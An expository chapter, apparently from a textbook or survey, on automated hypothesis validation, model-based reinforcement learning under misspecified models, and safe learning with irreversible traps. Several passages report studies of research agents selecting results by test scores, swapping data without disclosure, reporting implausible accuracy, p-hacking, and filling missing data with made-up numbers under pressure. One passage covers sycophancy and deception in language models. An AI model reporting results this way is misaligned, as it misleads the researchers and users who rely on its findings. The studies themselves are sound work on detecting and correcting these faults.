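Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, combined these ideas in a system of language-model agents called POPPER. A user gives it a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use for signalling). The system then goes through a cycle:

1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a null hypothesis to test. It sees the names of the tables and columns but none of the data in them, so the data cannot suggest the test.
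2. A second language model scores how well the test bears on the main hypothesis, and the system discards weak proposals.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code that produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running total. It stops when the total reaches 1/α or the allowed number of tests runs out.

In the ZAP70 example, each p-value is converted to an e-value using e = 0.5/√p. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third failed to produce a p-value, and the published total implies that this also halved the total. The fourth gave 0.00047, which brought the total to 30.78, past the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. Because of the conversion, a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 instead of 0.1 to reach the threshold alone.

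Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The target false positive rate was 10%. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of published hypotheses from six fields, and two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma |
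|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes that they are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early. POPPER's power, the share of true hypotheses it confirmed, was 64%, 58% and 59% on the three sets. Nine computational biologists who attempted the interleukin-2 task had similar power and error rates, though only a large difference would have been detectable with so few people. POPPER worked 9.7 times as fast as the biologists and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

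The mathematical guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis of each small test follows from the main one and each p-value is valid. A language model has to ensure both. The results above came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same e-value rule, the false-positive rate on interleukin-2 was 78%. Shuffled data are also a fairly easy test, because shuffling removes hidden common causes, which in real data can link a gene to a protein it does not regulate.

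### Selective reporting by research agents

POPPER's designers built it to control errors, but most research agents have no such controls. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of these agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which are open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task, sorting strings of symbols by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

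The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both use a scoring step to choose which experiment to take forward. This choice should be based on training and validation data, with the test data used only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure, then repeated the trial with the test scores reversed. The choices would have stayed the same if they did not depend on test scores. Instead, The AI Scientist v2 picked the original top candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the original bottom one 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory picked the original top candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

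The evidence on data leakage and choice of metrics is more mixed. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated, and did not always disclose this in the paper. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more on a task where Luo and colleagues had mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test cases, so a valid score should have been around 80% or 70%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the metrics in the prompt, which is arbitrary but not biased towards success.

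The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous scores. These made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when Luo and colleagues hid the scores.

These systems used older models, but newer models also select which results to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and told it to explain its choice. Agents running GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value below 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

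If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time. Luna's higher rate suggests that it also searched over subgroups and regression models. But when Gunsilius and colleagues ran agents' finished programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave false positives only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The errors came from choosing among analyses that were individually sound.

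Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not fix the problem because the data had influenced which tests to count. Gunsilius and colleagues instead use the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They rerun it on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. They then multiply the reported p-value by

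λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the original) / (how often it picks the analysis overall).

In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna reported a p-value of 0.012 and described its search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Correcting for the search, with a λ of 2.42, raises the p-value to 0.030. In the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

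Estimating λ took 640 reruns per dataset, and it was impossible in 19 of the 99 cases because no rerun picked the original analysis. The correction also misses real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance.

How much an agent selects depends on the task as well as the model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given data from a well-known study of minimum wages, it did not report the smallest of about 30 p-values, and its λ was almost exactly 1, although the same model had found effects in 74% of the empty trials.

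Pressure from users can make things worse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions it suggested ways to get a better result, such as removing data from unfavourable days. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that telling agents to look for support for a hypothesis hardly changed their estimates but reversed Claude Code's verdict on what the estimates meant, which a reader who checked only the statistics would have missed.

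*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included some tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to point this out. With neutral instructions, Claude Code did so every time and Codex 90% of the time. When the prompt encouraged them to confirm the published result, the rates fell to 70% and 60%, and the agents filled the gaps with numbers based on the published paper. Corrections for repeated testing can't fix these numbers, because no test produced them.

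Fixing the analysis before anyone sees the data would prevent most of this selection, but it would sacrifice the open-ended exploration that makes agents useful. When a language model labels the data, a researcher can also tune the prompt until the desired result appears. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will use the next model, since nobody can tune a prompt on a model that isn't out yet.

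Complete records help to catch faults that were not prevented. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for the four faults they studied, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about as good as guessing. It was right 74% of the time when also given the logs and code, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

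### What error control leaves out

The guarantees cover only the tests included in the calculation. If a machine runs the coin test on twenty fair coins and logs only the one whose score reached 20, the log will contain a valid e-value, but the chance of getting such a log could be as high as 64%.

A complete log doesn't show whether the machine considered the right hypothesis. At the water plant, each "low" hand sample multiplies the e-value against "normal" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two of them bring it to 81, well past the threshold of 20. They would also do so if the pipe were blocked and the town's supply were fine. Ville's inequality would still hold for the water at the sampling point, but it wouldn't limit the error rate for conclusions about the town's supply.

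The threshold of 20 also doesn't depend on the cost of each mistake. One "low" sample gives an e-value of only 9, which is too small to reject "normal" at the 5% level. But given the plant's costs, raising the dose was already the better choice before any sampling.

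## Acting on a model that is still being learned

Many systems have to learn while controlling something. Reinforcement learning is the study of such systems. The learner takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also fits a world model to its experience and plans with that model. This is the same cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, with the world model as the hypothesis. But the learner chooses most of its actions to earn reward rather than to test the model, and its evidence is whatever those actions produce.

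### One algorithm, step by step

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, set out an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO) and tried it on simulated robots, such as a one-legged machine called Hopper. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. It fits several neural networks (an ensemble) to all the real experience so far. Given a situation and an action, each network predicts the next situation and the reward.
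2. It takes an action in the real environment and records the result.
3. It picks many situations that it has really been in. From each one, it lets the current policy act inside the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
4. It adjusts the policy to earn more reward on these imagined steps, making 20 to 40 adjustments for each real step.
5. It acts with the new policy, and refits the networks as real data come in.

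Real steps are slow, so replacing many of them with quicker imagined ones can save a lot of time. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC is the same policy-learning method without a world model. The idea of practising in a learned model is much older than MBPO. Janner and colleagues point out that Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm of 1990 resembles the special case in which k is 1.

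The choice of k matters because each imagined step starts from the previous one, so errors carry over. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 15-step run has an 86% chance of having no errors, a 200-step run has a 13% chance, and a 500-step run has less than a 1% chance. On Hopper, the best results came from lengthening the runs from 1 step to 15 during training, though single steps kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning.

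The theory is far more pessimistic than these results. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, and the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε on average. For the policy that collected the data, Janner and colleagues prove that the true total reward is at least the predicted total minus

2γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound comes to 198. The total reward can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Taken literally, a related bound for short runs implies that the best run length is k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified using the model by measuring how fast its error grew as the policy moved away from the data, and found that the error grew more slowly when the model had more data. The case for acting on a learned model therefore depends on measurements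 in a particular environment.

### Dreamer 4

Minecraft is a common test for these methods because finding a diamond takes thousands of actions and each attempt starts in a new world. Dreamer, the algorithm in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds from scratch by acting in the game. Every Dreamer agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the other algorithms in the comparison found none. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Dreamer 4 learns without acting in the game. It fits a world model to 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trains its policy inside that model. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction because letting a half-trained robot act in the real world is often unsafe.

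A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the world model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. When Hafner and colleagues put the policy into the real game, it made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to diamonds, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated the recordings using a pretrained vision-language model. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of its hour-long episodes, while experienced people take about 20 minutes, but it was the first agent to find them after learning only from recordings.

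Two of Dreamer 4's precautions are aimed at errors that would mislead a planner. Half of the training sequences were selected because the player had accomplished a task, so Hafner and colleagues did not train the world model's predictions on them. Otherwise the model could have learned that attempts usually succeed. They also penalised the policy for straying from a frozen copy that imitated the human players. The penalty keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover, which matters because Dreamer 4 cannot check its model by trying actions in the game while it learns.

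### How planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner searches for actions with a high predicted reward. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to achieve high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

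Suppose the water plant has ten dosing schedules, each worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the schedule with the highest estimate. That estimate is 12 unless all ten are low, which happens once in 1,024 times, so the planner almost always overestimates the value of the schedule it picks by 2.

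The plant loses nothing here because all the schedules are equally good. Now suppose that nine familiar schedules are each worth 10, and the planner's estimates of them are off by 1 in either direction. A tenth schedule, which the plant has hardly ever tried, is worth 6, and its estimate is off by 6 in either direction. Half the time the estimate for the tenth is 12, while the estimates for the familiar schedules are never above 11. The planner therefore picks the worst schedule half the time because it has so little data on that schedule.

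A more accurate model makes such mistakes smaller but may not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies. If the planner can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good. This result is limited, because the two policies may differ only slightly in value and the planner may never consider either. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of exploitation cannot occur, which fits the experience with short runs in MBPO.

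### Ensembles, short runs and penalties

Averaging several models reduces the errors they make independently. If the planner averages two such models, the tenth schedule looks best only when both overestimate it, which has a probability of 1/4. With four models, the probability is about 1/16. But networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes, and if all four always make the same ones, the probability is still 1/2.

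A planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. If the penalty equals the likely error, the tenth schedule scores at most 12 − 6 = 6 and a familiar one scores at least 9 − 1 = 8, so the planner never picks the tenth. But a penalty can exclude good options. With a penalty of twice the likely error, the planner would reject the tenth schedule even if it were worth 13, because it would score at most 19 − 12 = 7, while the best familiar schedule would almost always score 9.

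Short runs and ensembles seem to work well together in simulation. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and actual returns on Hopper were highly correlated, and that across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, and suggests they are small because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. That check covered one task and three training runs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still lists exploitation as a central concern, and adds that a model with good prediction scores is not necessarily the most useful for learning a policy.

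An older experiment suggests that a learner can be too careful about exploitation. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018) compared ways to decide when to stop improving a policy inside the model and collect more real data. Using an ensemble of models to evaluate the policy worked well across environments. Stopping according to the policy's true performance, which a real learner could not know, was not the best method because it was too cautious, left too little room for exploration and produced a poor world model.

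The likely explanation is that acting on an overestimate helps to correct it. The planner tries the tenth schedule, gets 6 instead of the predicted 12, and refits the model. But if the model underestimates a schedule, a planner that acts on its best current estimates may never try it, and so never get the data to correct the error.

### Giving up on the better option

This can happen even to a learner that reasons perfectly. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) showed that a seller choosing among a finite number of prices may never learn the full truth about demand, even when following an optimal policy.

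For example, a learner might have two options. The known option gives an average reward of 0.45 per round. The new one gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and its success rate is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The new option's expected reward is 0.5 at first, so a learner that looks only one step ahead tries it. If the first try fails, the probability that the success rate is 0.7 falls to 0.3 by Bayes' rule. The expected reward is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the learner goes back to the known option. In general, the learner's estimate depends only on the difference between successes and failures, and it drops the new option as soon as failures outnumber successes. It never returns, because using the known option gives it no information about the new one.

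Suppose the success rate is really 0.7, and let q be the probability that failures ever take the lead. The first try fails with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, failures have to make up two places instead of one, which happens with probability q². Hence

q = 0.3 + 0.7q²,

and the relevant solution is q = 3/7, or about 43%. In those cases the learner gives up 0.25 per round for ever, and its reasoning contains no mistake.

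A patient learner keeps trying the new option for longer, because finding a good option would improve its results in many later rounds. The table shows the optimal rule for different discount factors. The discount factor is the weight given to each round relative to the one before.

| Discount factor | Lead of failures at which the learner stops | Chance of dropping the option for ever if it is better | Average number of tries if it is worse |
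|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one step ahead) | 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.9% | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.4% | 12.5 |

The chance never reaches zero for any discount factor below 1. Once the lead is large enough, another try is expected to lose more than it gains, and an unlucky streak can always produce such a lead. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyses a continuous-time version of the problem, and its results imply the same for every level of patience.

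### When none of the hypotheses is true

Now suppose that neither of the learner's two hypotheses is right. The new option's success rate is 0.48, which is still better than the known option's, but the learner considers only 0.7 and 0.3. In the long run, failures will outnumber successes by any given margin, so the learner is certain to drop the better option. A more patient learner will only take longer to do so. In the version by Fudenberg and colleagues, the learner also always ends up with the safe option if the true payoff is closer to the low hypothesis than to the high one.

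With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner might stop after 60 successes and 65 failures, nearly 99% sure that the success rate is 0.3. Yet a rate of 0.3 would produce 60 or more successes in 125 tries less than one time in 10,000. The learner is still confident because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, and 0.7 fits the data even worse. Separately checking whether any hypothesis fits the data would reveal the problem. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge this sort of objection and suggest that one can read their results as predictions of what happens before the learner runs such a check and rejects its model.

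With enough data, a Bayesian learner settles on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth, and the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write Q(y | x) for the true probability of result y after action x, and Q_θ(y | x) for the probability under hypothesis θ. If the learner takes action x a fraction σ(x) of the time, the divergence is

K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln[Q(y | x)/Q_θ(y | x)].

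The formula includes σ, so the best-fitting hypothesis depends on what the learner does. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a state in which each learner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the data those actions produce. The beliefs need not be true. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria.

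#### A belief that keeps being confirmed

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback plus noise, which ignores regression to the mean (the tendency for an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one).

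Suppose the instructor starts by criticising below-average performances and praising the others. The below-average ones are 0.8 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the next performance is average, so students improve by 0.8 after criticism. For the same reason, they decline by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticise some good performances too. The evidence keeps supporting this conclusion, however long the instructor continues. An instructor who cares about performance and very little about honest feedback ends up criticising nearly everyone.

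The instructor's error comes from the rule for choosing whom to praise and whom to criticize, not from a lack of variety in the data, since the instructor does both. If a coin toss decided instead, performance would not change on average after either praise or criticism, and the instructor would learn that neither has any effect, even with the same faulty model. Esponda and Pouzo note that the instructor could also learn the truth without changing the rule, by adding a number to the model for how strongly the first performance predicts the second. A water controller that raises the dose after every low reading can make the same mistake as the instructor, because a reading that was low by chance will tend to recover whatever the dose.

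#### A belief that never settles

Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a seller who can charge a low, middle or high price. The seller considers two incorrect hypotheses about demand, one under which the high price is best and one under which the low price is best. The profits below are on an arbitrary scale, and random noise is added to each.

| Price | Profit if high is best | Profit if low is best | True average profit |
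|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who is fairly sure that the high price is best will charge it and earn −1.3 on average. That is 2.3 away from the profit of 1 the seller expected, but only 1.7 away from the −3 predicted by the hypothesis that the low price is best, so the evidence favours the low price. Once the seller switches to the low price, the evidence favours the high price in the same way. The middle price gives no evidence either way, because both hypotheses predict the same profit there.

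The seller's long-run pricing depends on patience. An impatient seller charges the middle price when neither hypothesis is much more probable than the other. For a seller who ignores the future entirely, this happens when both probabilities are between 1/4 and 3/4. From then on, the seller gets no more evidence and charges the middle price for ever. A sufficiently patient seller never charges it, because finding out which hypothesis is true seems to be worth the cost, and instead keeps moving between the high and low prices indefinitely.

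The middle price is actually the best of the three, so the patient seller ends up worse off by 1 per unit of time. In Rothschild's problem, patience made the learner less likely to settle on the wrong option. Here it keeps the seller experimenting to find out which of two answers is true, when both are false.

#### How much a wrong model matters

A false model can still lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a tax whose rate rises with income. A worker who assumes that all income is taxed at the same average rate underestimates the tax on extra income and works too much. If the worker instead fits a straight line, with a fixed amount plus a constant rate on each unit of income, the model is still wrong about the tax as a whole. But it gives the correct rate on extra income at the level the worker earns, which is all the decision requires, so the worker chooses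 the best level of effort.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that the only outcomes that can last are uniform Berk–Nash equilibria. In these, the learner's action is best under every one of the best-fitting hypotheses, not just under one of several that fit equally well.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They consider sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If a model's picture of its users does not separate approval from accuracy, the approval it gets for agreeing counts as evidence that agreeing was accurate. They argue that, depending on the rewards, sycophancy can become stable or alternate with honest answers, and that even heavy penalties may fail to remove deception. They report that experiments on six families of models match the theory. Their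 argument relies on the strong assumption that a language model fits beliefs to feedback and then chooses the best action given those beliefs. A model could show the same pattern of answers for other reasons, such as having imitated agreeable text.

### When evidence corrects error

Under some conditions, a learner that acts on its own conclusions will still find the truth. Fudenberg and colleagues prove one such result for a learner with two hypotheses. It converges to the best action with probability 1 if one of the hypotheses is true, the actions it would take when certain are informative, and it is patient enough. A weaker condition is enough for its beliefs to settle, however patient it is. The same hypothesis must be at least as close to the truth as the other for every action, so that a change of action never makes the evidence switch from favoring one hypothesis to favoring the other.

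Acting can undermine each of these conditions. A set of hypotheses may be adequate for the situations where the data were collected, but a planner looking for high predicted rewards will tend to leave those situations. An action may be informative at first, but a learner that returns to the known option stops receiving evidence about the new one. And a patient learner gives up some immediate reward in every round. The water controller has four hours to restore the disinfectant level, so it cannot act as though it had unlimited time to learn.

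The theorem also assumes that the world stays the same and that the learner knows how its data arise. Both assumptions can fail when a system's actions affect what it later observes. For example, police who patrol more heavily where they have recorded more crime may record even more there because they are present to see it. A learner that treats those records as independent evidence will become more confident without learning much about where crime occurs.

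A small amount of deliberate testing can help with some of this. Suppose Rothschild's learner tried the new option one round in every hundred, however bad it looked. If one of its two hypotheses were true, it would eventually learn which. If the new option were the worse one, the learner would lose at most 0.0015 per round on average by testing it. Choosing those rounds at random would also prevent the instructor's mistake, because the circumstances would no longer determine the action. Random tests do not supply a missing hypothesis, but they provide data for checking the model's fit. The 0.0015 limit applies only if a failed test loses one round's reward and leaves the next round unchanged. An action that does permanent damage could cause a larger loss.

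## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner that picks a bad price or a bad slot machine loses one round's reward and can then choose again. Other actions can lead into a trap, a situation that the learner cannot leave and that rules out good results from then on. When a world may contain traps, no method of learning purely by trial can guarantee good results.

### Two untried valves

Suppose a controller has to open one of two valves that nobody has opened before. One connects the plant to a clean reservoir, which earns a reward of 1 in every round from then on. The other lets in a solvent that ruins the filters, and the reward is 0 forever. The reservoir is behind the left valve in world A and the right valve in world B, and the two worlds are otherwise identical.

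The controller observes the same things in both worlds before it opens a valve, so it opens the left valve with the same probability, p, in both. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in world A and pT in world B. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Any policy's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds.

Waiting does not help, even if the controller can earn 1/2 per round by leaving both valves shut. If it waits w rounds and then opens a valve, its regret averaged over the two worlds is w/2 + (T − w)/2, which is again T/2. A prior does not remove the problem either. If the controller assigns 99% probability to world A, opening the left valve has an expected regret of only T/100, but its regret in world B is still T.

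*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of this argument, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The controller learns with certainty which world it is in as soon as it opens a valve, but by then it can no longer use that knowledge.

### How standard theory avoids the problem

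Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of traps, which are states the learner cannot recover from. Some proofs divide time into episodes and return the learner to its starting point after each one. Others assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can always repair a mistake. Less obviously, some compare the learner with the best policy from the learner's current state. By that measure, a controller that has ruined its filters has no further regret, because no policy could do better with ruined filters.

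Kosoy points out that algorithms with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a learner acts at random in 1% of rounds, and one of its ten actions leads into a trap. It has a 0.1% chance of entering the trap in each round, so it has a 37% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 5,000. The occasional random tests that kept the last section's learners from settling on a false belief would eventually lead this learner into the trap.

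Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that falsely assuming every mistake can be repaired can do serious harm, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophic failure. Other false assumptions often do little harm. For example, an algorithm that expects bell-shaped noise usually works almost as well when the noise has a slightly different shape.

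### The danger of a guarantee

One way to try to save the theory is to require less of the agent. Let V*(h) be the expected future reward of the best policy after history h, with later rewards discounted, and let V^π(h) be the same quantity for the agent's own policy π. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V^π(h) shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every world that a computer program could simulate. This requirement seems modest because an agent in a trap meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

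Cohen and colleagues proved that it is still too much. Their theorem needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that in the true world no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Then any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action nine times and never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
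2. Some computable world matches the true one exactly until the tenth try, after which every reward is the maximum for ever. The agent never makes the tenth try, so its experience is the same in both worlds.
3. In that other world, the agent keeps passing up a perfect future and, by the No Heaven assumption, goes on earning clearly less. Its gap does not shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.
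4. The agent must therefore try every course of action again and again for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of them destroys it with probability at least 0.001 each time, its chance of surviving N tries is at most 0.999^N, which falls to zero.

The agent avoids destroying itself only if it stops having opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, since a capable agent in the real world normally could. They exempt a chess program, which never had that ability. A similar theorem holds for agents whose gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero only on average over time.

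The theorem does not specify when the destruction would happen, and it might come long after any real system has stopped running. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats every computable world as possible, including ones where the tenth dose of solvent brings paradise. The result would not apply to an agent that could safely rule out such worlds in advance, but that agent would need to know which worlds to rule out. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he never ruled out because he never tried it.

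AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, avoids this problem by giving up the guarantee. It starts with a prior over all computable worlds, updates it by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents Laurent Orseau's proof that such an agent can stop exploring for good, like the learner in Rothschild's problem. If the world later changes so that the neglected action becomes worthwhile, the agent never finds out.

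Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high, but whether stopping is reasonable depends on the agent's prior. Leike proves that for any weighting of the computable worlds used to score agents, some prior makes AIXI score almost as badly as any agent could. A Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior might explore the solvent valve and avoid the reservoir.

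### Delegating to an advisor

If an agent cannot learn about traps by trying them, it has to learn about them from an outside source. In Kosoy's setup, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation must take one of the best long-run actions with probability greater than some ε. An operator who never touches the solvent valve but sets doses at random would qualify, as long as the probability of choosing the best dose is always greater than ε.

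The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then repeats four steps:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses still on the list. If the advisor would never take this action according to any one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
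3. It updates its probabilities on the result and, if it delegated, on the advisor's choice.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 works because the advisor avoids traps, so an action that the advisor might take is safe. Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, the agent might have to delegate forever because of one far-fetched hypothesis. The step also creates a small chance, at most η(N − 1), that the agent will drop the true hypothesis.

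The number of delegations stays low because the agent learns from each one. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor should reduce its uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to ηε. That uncertainty starts at only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε).

The agent's planning horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With suitable settings, total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret rises by a factor of 1,000 and the number of delegations by a factor of about 10. Regret is relative to the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor.

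### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states, but the sensors in a real plant hardly ever give exactly the same readings twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead treat each situation as a point in n-dimensional space, such as a set of n sensor readings. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened.

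Avoiding catastrophe is a much stricter goal than keeping average regret low. If the risk of catastrophe at each of T steps is 1/√T, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, but the agent becomes practically certain to cause at least one catastrophe.

To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

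Even so, they prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. With L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over that many wrong actions the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000.

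The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a fairly simple rule from a known set of candidates. The agent gives each candidate a weight, which it adjusts when it asks the mentor questions at random times. In each new situation, it uses the weights to choose a rule and works out which action follows from it. If the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar recorded situation, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weighting limits how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits the damage from each mistake.

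Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 2, these rates are T^(−1/5) and T^(9/10).

An agent could satisfy this guarantee by staying safe and doing nothing useful, if the mentor did the same. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward while asking ever fewer questions, in a world that never resets and where its actions determine what it faces next. The 2025 paper concludes that it can. It measures regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins the filters, the lost reward counts against it in every later round.

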